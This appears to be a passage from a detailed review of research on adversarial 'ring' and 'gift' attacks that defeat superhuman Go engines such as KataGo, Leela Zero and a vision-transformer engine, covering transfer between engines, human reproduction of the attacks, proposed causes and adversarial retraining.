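The adversary loses to beginners, so ordinary skill cannot explain its wins. Pelrine is a good player, and the same argument doesn't automatically apply to him. A rough calculation helps. The European Go Federation's rating system, which Wang and colleagues use in their own estimates, gives player A's chance of beating player B as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{3300-G_A}{3300-G_B}\right)^{7}}$$

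where *G* is a player's rating. Wang and colleagues put a 2-dan player at 2,200 points and a 4-dan player at 2,400, so a 6-dan player should have about 2,600. The top European professional had 2,830. With these numbers, a 6-dan amateur beats that professional in about 6 per cent of games, and the chance of winning six or more games out of nine is about one in 360,000.

FAR AI calls Leela Zero superhuman at 100,000 visits but makes no such claim for 4,096 visits, so its strength at the lower setting is uncertain. We don't need a precise figure to conclude that Pelrine's wins came from the attack. Even if he had a one-in-four chance of winning each ordinary game, which would make Leela Zero much weaker than a top professional, he would win six or more games out of nine in only about one in a hundred such series.

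Pelrine also won far more often than the adversary, which won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero. The intervals for the two win rates do not overlap. Search may explain part of the gap, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits a move against the adversary, about ten times as many as in its nine games against Pelrine. But it took far more than a tenfold increase in KataGo's visits to reduce the adversary's win rate against it from 97 to 82 per cent. Unless search helps Leela Zero much more than it helps KataGo, most of the difference is probably due to the attacker.

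### ELF OpenGo, SAI, FineArt and Golaxy

There is much less evidence for human wins over the other engines. Wang and colleagues report in a single sentence that people outside the team have reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo and, as transfer, against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and SAI. The sentence includes no player names, dates, scores or search settings. Team members played all the games in *Human games*. Records of the outside games may well exist on a Go server or a video site, but the sentence includes no references to them.

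This is most regrettable for ELF OpenGo, because ELF and KataGo are the most independent pair in the attack experiments. That one bare sentence is the most direct record of a person beating ELF. Other sources give good reasons to believe that ELF has the weakness. The adversary won 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF, and Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote in an online comment that its wins against both ELF and Leela Zero came from the cyclic attack. The published scores don't show how the games were won, so this rests on his word. KataGo's developer, David Wu, also wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that ELF had misjudged ring positions when he tested it.

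The same sentence is the most direct evidence that the attack works against SAI. Because SAI is a fork of Leela Zero, even a full game record against it would add less evidence of transfer than one against ELF.

The evidence for FineArt is somewhat better. A video on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, shows a series of ring positions that KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy all misjudge. Wang cited the video in the same comment but cautioned that someone had set up the positions as tests, so they do not show that a player could steer either closed engine into a ring from an empty board. His team had not confirmed the result and was trying to get access to FineArt to test it. The paper nevertheless counts FineArt, but not Golaxy, among the engines that people have attacked successfully. Presumably someone had by then played games against FineArt, but the paper does not say who.

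The evidence is weakest for Golaxy. Tseng and colleagues list it among the engines against which the cyclic attack "works", and FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the same list. Tseng and colleagues cite the engine's own website for Golaxy and a Wikipedia article for FineArt, which identify the engines but are not evidence that anyone beat them. "Works" could mean that someone won a game or only that the engine misjudged a prepared position. The second reading is safer for Golaxy because the most direct record is the Bilibili video.

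Tseng and colleagues also say that both closed engines probably follow the same design principles as the others. This is a plausible guess, and if correct it would make a shared weakness less surprising, but it does not add to the documentation of one.

### Why a person is a better test than the adversary

Unlike the adversary, which has learned what KataGo tends to do, Pelrine had learned a plan. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the strategy as simple enough to teach to a person, who can then beat these engines unaided. When an engine makes an unexpected move, a person can see what has changed on the board and find another way to close the ring.

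An experienced player who had watched both kinds of attacker explained the difference in the online discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. For most of the game the attacker is losing, and the engine rates many moves as almost equally good. Engines differ in which of these moves they prefer, and any of them might happen to wreck the attack, even if the engine hasn't detected it. A cautious attacker leaves few moves that would wreck the attack, while an attacker trained against one network can leave many, as long as that network rarely plays them.

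A hypothetical example shows why training favours the less cautious plan. Suppose plan A gives the opponent two chances to spoil the attack by accident, each with a probability of 5 per cent, so the plan survives about 90 per cent of the time. Plan B gives six chances, but KataGo takes each only 1 per cent of the time, so the plan survives 94 per cent of the time and the adversary learns to prefer it. Against an engine with other habits, which takes each chance 10 per cent of the time, plan A survives 81 per cent of the time and plan B only 53 per cent.

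The same commenter noticed that human attackers are more careful than the adversary once they are winning. They almost always shut off every means of escape, including those that would matter only if the engine suddenly started responding to the danger. The commenter thought this care makes people's habits transfer better, but that most people are less reliable than the adversary against KataGo because they have practised less. These are one observer's impressions, without counts, but they fit the results against Leela Zero.

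Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits shows another way to make the attack depend less on an engine's habits. By move 95, he had built a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the ring. An attacker who can arrange this does not need to know the engine's habits, since any strong engine is likely to find the best move and complete the ring.

Pelrine's wins are strong evidence that the two engines share a weakness. He took an idea that a program had found by playing KataGo and changed the moves to suit Leela Zero, without access to Leela Zero's network outputs while planning them, and the idea still worked. A memorised sequence that happened to fool both engines would explain this poorly.

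The attack may not require a player of his strength. A user in RobertJasiek's thread mentioned that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had reported exploiting the weakness in KataGo. No comparable report shows how strong a person must be to beat Leela Zero this way.

### Missing attempts and unexplained losses

A single win is enough to show that an engine can lose to the attack, but it says little about how often. FAR AI does not state how many times Pelrine tried to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. If an attacker wins each game with probability *p*, the chance of at least one win in *n* attempts is

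$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the adversary's win rate of 6.1 per cent, a player making ten attempts would win at least once about 47 per cent of the time. The published game is therefore compatible with either a high or a low win rate at that setting.

The nine games at 4,096 visits are more useful as a measurement because their total is known, but the sample is small. One person played all of them and may have improved during the series, so even the wide interval in the table may be too narrow.

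Selective reporting is a greater concern for the wins by outsiders. Someone who beats FineArt with a ring has good reason to report it, but someone who loses ten times in a row will probably give up without telling anyone. Without the failed attempts, we can't tell from the reports whether FineArt, SAI or ELF OpenGo is as easy to beat as KataGo, or whether a few patient players each got lucky once.

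Because a person can adapt, the size of the weakness is also harder to judge. Pelrine could avoid any kind of ring that Leela Zero seemed to read correctly and look for one that it misread. His success shows that a skilled player can reach at least some rings that the engine misreads, but not that it misreads most rings or the same ones as KataGo.

His three losses to Leela Zero could reveal more about this than another win would, but FAR AI does not explain how they happened. Leela Zero may have detected the threat and defended, which would mean it evaluates some rings correctly. It may never have formed a ring. Or, like JBXKata005, it may have lost the ring and still won on points, in which case his loss would count as another successful attack.

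## A transformer engine built to test the cause

Pelrine's games make it unlikely that the weakness is peculiar to KataGo, but they don't explain why a separately trained engine would share it. One likely cause is that all the open engines use convolutional networks. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had a specific hypothesis about how such a network might fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a strong engine without a convolutional backbone.

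### Wu's hypothesis

In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. KataGo's pooling layers bypass this limit by summarising the whole board, which helps with questions such as who is ahead, but the summary may not show which stones are connected.

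Wu thinks training could easily settle on a scheme in which liberty counts pass between the stones of a group. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Counts also travel from west to east, and each stone adds up what it receives from both sides.

A simplified version shows where this goes wrong. Number the stones of a chain in order and let ℓ be the number of liberties beside each stone, with no liberty shared between stones. After *t* layers, stone *i* has a count of

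$$C_i(t)=\sum_{j=-t}^{t}\ell_{i+j}$$

If the chain has two ends, the count stops growing once it includes every stone, and it is correct. A ring has no ends, so the count keeps growing, adding the same liberties again each time around. For a ring of *k* stones with *L* liberties, the average count is (2*t* + 1)*L*/*k*.

A ring of 24 stones with 6 liberties should lose a race to capture an inner group with 8. After 40 layers, however, the ring's average liberty count is 81 × 6/24, or about 20, so it seems to be winning easily. An open chain of 24 stones with 6 liberties would get the correct count of 6.

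Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring, KataGo often evaluated them correctly, even if the inner group was still surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group. But he had not found the counting scheme inside the network. A group of interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, looked into a related liberty-counting problem but made little progress.

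Under this hypothesis, training doesn't correct the mistake because the positions that expose it are rare. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, occur in every game, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included, and training on so few of these positions does little to teach it this. Wu points out that programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine that explores a network of connections and forget to mark the places it has visited.

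He was more than 70 per cent confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason for the weakness. When asked whether a transformer would do better, he thought it could go either way, so he made no firm prediction from his hypothesis about the experiment that followed.

### The same training with a different network

A vision transformer divides an image, here a Go board, into patches. In every layer, each patch can draw on information from all the others, with weights that the network calculates for each board position. Tseng and colleagues used patches of two by two points, so a full-sized board, padded with an extra row and column, has 100 patches. The network can combine information about stones on opposite edges within one layer, without relaying it through neighbouring patches.

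Tseng and colleagues otherwise kept most of KataGo, including its input features, output layers and search, and trained their engine by nearly the same self-play procedure. This makes the experiment easier to interpret, because the main change is the one under test. The engine shares some code with KataGo, but not its weights or self-play games.

Training began with a network of 4 layers and moved on to 8 and then 16. Each larger network first learned from the games of its smaller predecessors and then played its own. None of the games came from KataGo. The final network has about 29 million weights, compared with 47 million in the KataGo network that the original adversary targeted.

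Training the engine took 1,247 V100 GPU-days, less than 6 per cent of what Tseng and colleagues estimate for KataGo. The figure they give is 563 GPU-days, their estimate for the same training if they had not mistakenly used an inefficient number format that slowed the runs.

### How strong the transformer is

If the transformer were a mediocre player, its losses would be weak evidence about superhuman engines, so Tseng and colleagues measured its strength in several ways. In matches against KataGo networks, it rated 1,125 Elo points above the 2022 KataGo network playing with a single visit. Adding this to an earlier estimate for that network gives the transformer a rating of 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the human record of 3,877. At 65,536 visits, the estimate is 3,974, which is superhuman by a fairly small margin.

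The engine also played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place in the rankings at its peak, ahead of several KataGo bots. Most of its opponents were people, and it usually gave them a handicap of one to six stones. Professionals seldom play on KGS, so these results show only that the engine is much stronger than strong amateurs.

Tseng and colleagues then paid two professionals for three games. The engine beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, with 90 minutes per player. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won his first game and lost his second, both with five minutes per player plus overtime. In these games and on KGS, the engine ran 64 searches in parallel, which made it faster but slightly weaker, with an estimated rating of 3,848.

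Two wins in three games are consistent with almost any level of play near the top, because the exact binomial interval for the win rate runs from 9 to 99 per cent. Li had also agreed to avoid a particular opening in the game he lost. The games support the claim that the engine plays at a professional level, but the claim that it is superhuman depends on the rating estimate.

### The ring attack still works

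The unchanged adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer, which had only 512 visits a move, far fewer than it needs to reach top human level. The result is still surprising, because the adversary had trained only against a convolutional engine.

The adversary's 78 per cent win rate after further training is stronger evidence, because the transformer then had 65,536 visits. The figure of about 400 GPU-days for that extra training is idealised in the same way as the transformer's 563; the actual figure was 711. Including its earlier training, the adversary took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists, but not that an attack trained from scratch would need little compute.

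The new adversary has a distinct style, filling most of the board and tending to build the ring near the centre, around a small inner group. In a typical win described on FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had its inner group in place by move 49. The transformer completed the ring around it at move 248 and captured the inner group at move 255, which would normally end the danger. But the adversary played back into the empty space and formed a second inner group. By move 283 the ring could not escape, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

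Pelrine also beat the transformer without help from a program during the game. He faced the same 65,536-visit version that had played the professionals. He copied the shape of the inner group from some of the original adversary's wins and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early to avoid losing. It did not, and resigned at move 244. He found this the easiest of the four attacks he tried to reproduce in that series of experiments. If the transformer had learned to read rings very differently, his old plan should have needed more adjustment.

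The clearest evidence comes from a position that requires no attacker. Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11×11 position that contains a ring and that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the average fell to 1.7 per cent. Wu had seen the same sensitivity in KataGo.

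More search corrected the mistake in this small position. At 2,048 visits, the transformer estimated White's chances in the unbroken version at 6.5 per cent.

The adversary beats the transformer even on 13×13 boards, which are only slightly larger than the 12×12 boards on which the attack starts to work against KataGo. If the transformer lost because 16 layers are too few to analyze a large ring, it should do noticeably better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few more layers would probably not help, though they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would.

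### What the control network adds

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. It learned faster than the smallest transformer and ended slightly stronger than the 8-layer one. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network very often, so its attack does not depend on a quirk of transformers.

In both training runs, the original adversary began to win early, and it won more often as the engines became stronger. Its win rate fell each time Tseng and colleagues replaced the transformer with a larger, randomly initialized one. The rate rose again while the new network was still learning from its predecessors' games, before it had played any of its own.

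This pattern doesn't prove that strength causes the weakness, because the adversary simulates KataGo's moves and a stronger engine may play more like KataGo, making the adversary's predictions more accurate. The pattern does make it unlikely that the transformer was vulnerable only because Tseng and colleagues stopped its training too early. At equal strength, the convolutional network was somewhat easier to beat, so the type of network may still have a small effect.

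Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though their result shows only that an engine can have the weakness without convolution. KataGo could still be double-counting liberties in the way Wu described while the transformer fails for another reason. But it would be a strange coincidence if two unrelated mechanisms both failed on rings and both recovered when one stone broke the loop.

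It seems more likely that only part of Wu's hypothesis was wrong. A transformer can combine information from the whole board, but it doesn't have to learn which stones form a loop. If a cruder rule works in almost every training game, either kind of network can learn that rule instead.

### The flying dagger opening

The transformer's loss to Li revealed another weakness it shares with KataGo. Li chose the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated sequence of moves in one corner, associated with the professional Mi Yuting. The transformer made some slight inaccuracies and then, according to KataGo's analysis, larger mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38. Li had a considerable advantage by move 61 and kept it for the rest of the game.

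Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same opening, so Wu added positions from it to the training games. KataGo starts about 14 per cent of its self-play games from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Tseng and colleagues did not have access to these positions, and their engine, trained without them, apparently developed the same fault. In the rematch, the transformer's play gave Li a chance to play the flying dagger at move 11, but he declined, as agreed.

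The evidence is weak because it comes from one game. The opening is also hard for everyone, so two engines can both play it badly without sharing a blind spot. An independent test would compare their evaluations of the same positions.

The flying dagger needs no ring, so a faulty way of counting around loops cannot explain it. With both the flying dagger and the ring attack, self-play seems to give an engine too little practice with the critical positions. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang named the flying dagger and the ladder as weaknesses that were once widespread among Go engines. He suggested that similar training methods and networks might lead engines to learn similar rules of thumb.

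### A hybrid network trained on human games

The transformer experiment changed the network but kept self-play. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful comparison because its two full-board networks learned without self-play, from a million games between strong amateurs on Tygem, an online Go server. One is an ordinary convolutional network with 10 blocks. The other, ResTNet, also has 10 blocks, but three are transformer blocks placed between the convolutional ones.

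Ju and colleagues first tested both networks on 24 of the adversary's published games against KataGo, each of which contains a ring. They added an output that predicts who will own each point at the end, from 1 for Black to −1 for White, and measured the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *y* is the true owner of a point and *ŷ* is the prediction. A wrong prediction made with full confidence has an error of 4, and a network that always predicts 0, meaning "undecided", has an error of 1.

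The convolutional network had an average error of 2.58, and its error was above 3 in half of the games, so it was often confidently wrong. ResTNet's average error was much lower, at 1.07, but still no better than answering "undecided" every time. ResTNet beat that baseline in 13 of the 24 games, and the convolutional network beat it in 4.

In the second test, both networks played against the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each.

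| Network | Mean squared error on rings | Games lost to the adversary | Accuracy on ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 10 blocks | 2.58 | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| ResTNet, 10 blocks | 1.07 | 23.9% | 80.0% |

ResTNet lost less often than the convolutional network from each of the 24 positions. Greater playing strength can hardly explain this. Against four early KataGo networks, the convolutional network won 53.6 per cent of its games and ResTNet won 60.9 per cent, a difference of only about 50 Elo points.

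These results suggest that network design can reduce the problem, which seems to conflict with the transformer experiment. But the adversary in these games had trained on KataGo and never adapted to ResTNet. Against the pure transformer, it won 2.5 per cent of its games before adapting and 78 per cent afterwards, even though the transformer searched far more in the later games. ResTNet's 23.9 per cent is therefore probably a lower limit on how often an adversary that adapted to it could win. The percentages for the two engines are also not directly comparable, because the games against ResTNet began with the ring already built.

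The convolutional network learned only from human games and still misread most of the rings, so the weakness can arise without self-play. Ju and colleagues suggest that training ResTNet through self-play might make it even harder to attack, but they did not try this, and the pure transformer's record gives little reason for optimism.

The 10-block network may be failing because it has only about 20 convolutional layers, too few to carry information from the far side of a large ring. That lack of depth would not explain the failures of KataGo's 40-block network.

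### Explanations that remain

The only thing all these failures have in common is a neural network that learned from games in which large, endangered rings are rare. KataGo and the transformer use different kinds of network. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games, and the others learned mainly from self-play. The scarcity of examples, in human games as well as self-play, is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation.

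Self-play may still make the problem worse. Tseng and colleagues point out that an engine practising against itself meets only one opponent, with its own strength and way of judging positions, so the missing examples tend to stay missing. According to Wang, the result did not surprise some specialists in games between several learning programs, who consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play leaves exploitable gaps. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the methods that produced a strong engine for the board game Stratego. Neither they nor Ju and colleagues have tested either approach on rings.

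The shared training procedure is harder to assess as a separate cause. The transformer inherited nearly all of KataGo's procedure, so its losses cannot rule out any part of it. Ju and colleagues used training games from a different source, but their networks also learned to predict moves and results. A strong engine trained on a different principle would be a better test, but none of the engines in these experiments is known to be one.

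An explanation that blames deep learning as a whole can easily be too vague to test. Wu gives a more specific explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, which took place after the research on the attack. He says people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake, but he puts more weight on rare data and rules of thumb than on convolution.

His example concerns eyes. An eye is usually false, meaning it will not keep a group alive, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a group that loops back on itself, a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon, two such "false" eyes can both be real. The shape fools people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. A network seems to need many varied examples, and it applies the ordinary rule to any cases it has not seen.

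This suggests how engines could learn the same mistake without sharing any games. In the earlier discussion, Wu compared two ways of assessing a group's liberties. One counts each empty point next to the group once. The other adds up numbers from stone to stone, and fails when the stones form a loop. The two agree in nearly every position that arises in normal play, so training on those games hardly favours either, and a network learns whichever is easier. If the same shortcut is easy for many kinds of network to learn, separate training runs will tend to produce it.

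In the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum user said that large loops are more common in toroidal Go, in which the edges of the board join up, and asked whether KataGo should train on that version as well. If scarce examples are the main problem, an engine trained on such a board should read loops better without any hand-made ring positions. If it still misread them, the difficulty would lie more in how networks learn. KataGo has also added support for transformers since Tseng and colleagues' experiment, so repeating their test with a stronger engine should now be easier.

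### The comparison with image classifiers

Researchers already knew that a small change to a picture, designed to fool one image classifier, often fools another. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter argued that the ring attack was a problem with one engine. He withdrew the claim after Wang described the results against other engines, and added that he should have remembered the work on images.

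Image classifiers that researchers compare have often learned from the same labelled pictures, so several networks can pick up the same misleading patterns if those patterns help predict the labels. A Go engine, by contrast, generates most or all of its own training games. The transformer and KataGo have no training games in common, so nothing peculiar to one set of games can explain why both misread rings.

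Transfer between Go engines is therefore the more surprising result, but their training games are less independent than their separate origins suggest. Every engine plays to win under the same rules, so strong players tend to reach similar positions and avoid others. The positions that never came up in training are more useful for predicting shared mistakes than the identity of the players.

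## When the attack fails but the misjudgment remains

If every engine learns the same shortcut because examples are scarce, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo should misread rings about as badly as KataGo does. Yet the adversary trained on KataGo lost to them in about 19 of every 20 games. These engines may judge most of the dangerous positions correctly, or they may misjudge them but seldom face them because the adversary rarely manages to create them.

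The adversary's chance of winning a game is roughly a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{win}) = r \cdot m \cdot c$$

Here *r* is the probability that the game reaches a position where a large ring is in real danger, *m* is the probability that the engine misjudges that position until it is too late, and *c* is the probability that the adversary then completes the capture and wins. Two hypothetical engines both have a *c* of 0.8. The first gets into such positions in 90 per cent of its games but misjudges only 5 per cent of them. The second gets into them in 5 per cent of its games and misjudges 90 per cent. Each loses 3.6 per cent of its games, about the rate at which ELF OpenGo lost. Against an attacker who could always build the ring and finish the capture, the first would lose 5 per cent of its games and the second 90 per cent.

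A win rate alone cannot distinguish these engines, but their evaluations of rings already on the board can.

### Adversaries that fit one checkpoint

In several cases in KataGo's history, the reason for an adversary's low win rate later became clearer. The project publishes its checkpoints, saved copies of the network from successive stages of training, so researchers can play one adversary against many closely related versions of its target.

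The adversary that Wang and colleagues tuned to KataGo's 60-block network of May 2023 did much worse against an 18-block one. Tseng and colleagues trained the same adversary further on a series of 18-block checkpoints, moving to newer ones as KataGo released them. This "continuous adversary" won 65 per cent of its games against the 18-block network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits. By then KataGo had done 3.3 times as much training on ring positions as the May network had. The 18-block networks evidently still had the weakness, so much of the earlier gap probably came from the adversary's poor fit to the 18-block network rather than from that network handling rings better.

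Tseng and colleagues found a clearer case in a separate experiment, where they trained a KataGo network and an adversary in alternation for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did badly even against the network it was training on when that network used 16 or more visits. But the adversary from round 9 beat all the earlier networks, including those three, at 4,096 visits, so the earlier failures did not show that KataGo had learned to read rings. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 had apparently settled on a mediocre version of the attack, and two of them had also trained only briefly.

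Transfer can be much easier in one direction than in the other. The round-9 adversary won 66 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network. The continuous adversary, which had trained against the December network, won only 5 per cent against the round-9 network. Both networks descend from KataGo's main run, so they are not independent engines, but the results show that a low win rate can reflect the choice of adversary as much as the engine. The round-9 adversary might do better against Leela Zero than the original adversary did, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

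### The gift adversary

The best evidence that an engine can share a misjudgment without losing to the attack comes from what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, which does not involve rings. To look for a new exploit, they took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned the ring strategy, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned the gift attack and won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits.

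The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The adversary first prepares a nearly dead group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo then plays a pointless stone there, which lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could take one stone back at once, but here that would recreate an earlier position, so the rule forbids it. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye, and the group lives.

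*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98 per cent by move 24. From move 206, it repeatedly offered two stones where the adversary could not yet profit. After move 263, the same offer would let the adversary save its group at the top, but KataGo still made it at move 344. KataGo made the same kind of mistake on the left side at move 366, which decided the game.

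The mistake is hard to explain because KataGo trained under superko rules, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves those rules forbid. Even without superko, the gift would gain nothing.

The gift adversary did far worse against other targets. It won no games against the 2022 KataGo network or the transformer, even when they used only 4 visits, and its results against older 18-block networks were much weaker than against the December one. Tseng and colleagues considered two explanations. Either only recent KataGo networks have this blind spot, or the adversary had learned to set the trap only for its own target. After they told David Wu about the attack, he found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift adversary's games. He therefore thought the second explanation more likely.

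So the older networks had the blind spot but rarely lost because of it. The evidence is thin, because Tseng and colleagues report Wu's finding in one sentence, without naming the networks or giving the number of positions. They report no evaluations of gift positions for the transformer, so its clean record could mean either that it lacks the blind spot or that it has the blind spot but doesn't lose because of it.

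Pelrine's attempts to copy the gift attack show that the two explanations can also be hard to tell apart. He succeeded against the December network at 1 visit. At 256 and 512 visits he could still build the required shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo did not offer the gift. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the gift has to look better than any move elsewhere, but KataGo must not search the area closely enough to find the refutation. A human can hardly control both conditions. Ring attacks are easier because they work better the less KataGo searches near the ring. When KataGo does not offer the gift, it may have found the refutation, or it may only have found a more valuable move elsewhere.

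### Wu's test of three other engines

Wu also directly tested engines outside the KataGo family. In an online discussion of the ring attack, he described loading test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo and looking at their policy and value outputs. He reported that all three misjudged the rings very badly, just as KataGo does.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, because nobody had to steer the engines. It also adds MiniGo, which Wang and colleagues' transfer test did not include and which seems about as independent of KataGo as ELF OpenGo is. Wu accepted that differences in style would make some engines fall into the attack more readily than others, but he thought the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. He expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently.

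The test was informal. Wu described it in a sentence or two of a comment and did not give the positions, their number, the network versions or the engines' outputs, or mention control positions, such as the same boards with the ring broken. He knew what he was looking for and may well have started from positions that KataGo was known to misread. That would be a sensible way to check for a shared mistake, but it could not show how often each engine misreads rings overall, or whether ELF OpenGo misreads some that KataGo gets right.

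Policy and value outputs also describe the network before any search. There is evidence that search does not always correct Leela Zero's error, since Pelrine beat it at 100,000 visits, but there is no such evidence for MiniGo. Still, Wu built the strongest of these engines and knows how to read their outputs, and a gross error on a ring is easy to see. Given his report, the low win rates are much more likely to have come from poor steering than from sound judgment by the engines, though the report isn't enough to estimate *m*.

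### Extra stones in ordinary positions

A more systematic study of misjudged positions appeared around the same time as the first attack on KataGo. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that engines misjudge after a trivial change. They took positions from finished games and added one or two stones in settled territory, where the stones could make no difference. They tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, an AlphaZero-style engine that some of the team had described in an earlier paper.

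To decide whether a change was trivial and whether an engine had erred, they used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits as an examiner. Let *s* be the original position and *s′* the altered one, *v* the tested engine's estimate of the winning chance and *V* the examiner's. An altered position counted as an error in value if

$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1,\qquad |v(s)-V(s)|\le 0.15,\qquad |v(s')-V(s')|\ge 0.5$$

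The first search looked for positions where the added stones barely change the true winning chance and the engine judged the original position about right, but its estimate for the altered position is off by at least 50 percentage points. A second search looked for altered positions where the engine's preferred move lowers its winning chance by at least 50 percentage points. The table gives the share of games in which the team found at least one error with up to two added stones, when the engines used their networks without look-ahead search.

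| Engine | Games with an error in value | Network evaluations per game | Games with an error in the move | Network evaluations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 6,152 | 92% | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 37,533 | 97% | 17,218 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 11,108 | 97% | 16,387 |
| CGI | 100% | 40 | 96% | 16,495 |

Search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 50 visits, KataGo still misjudged the value of at least one altered position in 58 per cent of 19 AlphaGo Zero games, and chose a bad move in 68 per cent. Three amateurs checked 100 examples from all the experiments and could quickly confirm that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. They recognised every bad move made by a network alone, but only 70 per cent of those made after a search.

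These results show that all four engines make errors an amateur can recognise, but not that they make the same errors. Lan and colleagues searched separately for each engine, and they report no test of one engine's positions on the other three. The percentages don't measure how many errors the engines share, because an average game yields about 600,000 altered positions and a single error among them counts as a success for the attack. The four engines could therefore each fail in every game without ever failing on the same position.

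Wang and colleagues objected that the positions are unrealistic. The network's input includes recent moves, so an added stone makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. They also argued that an attacker who could force a move on KataGo would have easier ways to win. That second objection applies to attacks but not to a comparison of judgments, where nobody has to reach the position in play. The first applies to both. Lan and colleagues found that KataGo relies heavily on the last move. When they averaged its policy over two orderings of the same moves, the share of AlphaGo Zero games with a bad move fell from 84 to 58 per cent for one added stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent for two. Some of the errors in their study are therefore reactions to an unusual move history.

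Lan and colleagues' method is good at finding mistakes that KataGo avoids when it searches longer, but poor at finding mistakes that engines share. Its examiner is KataGo, which misreads rings at 800 visits. If a tested engine misread a ring in the same way, its estimate would agree with the examiner's and the method would record no error. Lan and colleagues tried to make the examiner more reliable by having it also consider the best move from the original position, but this helps only if the examiner evaluated that position correctly.

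Lan and colleagues could find positions that engines misjudged but could not steer an engine into them, which they called an open problem. The ring attack later solved this problem for KataGo and one class of positions.

### What targeted training changed

If an engine loses because such positions are missing from its training games, adding them should help, and it did. Wu kept adding ring positions to KataGo's training as players online found other versions of the attack, until a few tenths of a per cent of the games started from one. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary. The adversary won the other 5.9 per cent, almost exactly its win rate against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits.

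That figure meant little for the May network. Another 168 million steps of training raised the adversary's win rate to 47 per cent, even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits, and the adversary still won 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

The same thing happened in 2024. In February, Wu added positions from the continuous adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary on the May 2024 network, which they call the big adversary because it makes larger, oblong rings.

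| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Tuned to this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Tuned to this network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Big | 65,536 | 35% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
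| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

The big adversary's extra training took 293 GPU-days, compared with an estimated 41,511 for KataGo's network up to that point. Tseng and colleagues stopped the training because of the cost, although the win rate was still rising.

On the May 2024 network, one ring attack won 3 per cent of its games and another won 75 per cent, at the same number of visits. The low figure probably reflects better judgment, since KataGo had recently trained on those very positions. But the improvement covered rings like those in the training positions and did not extend to larger ones.

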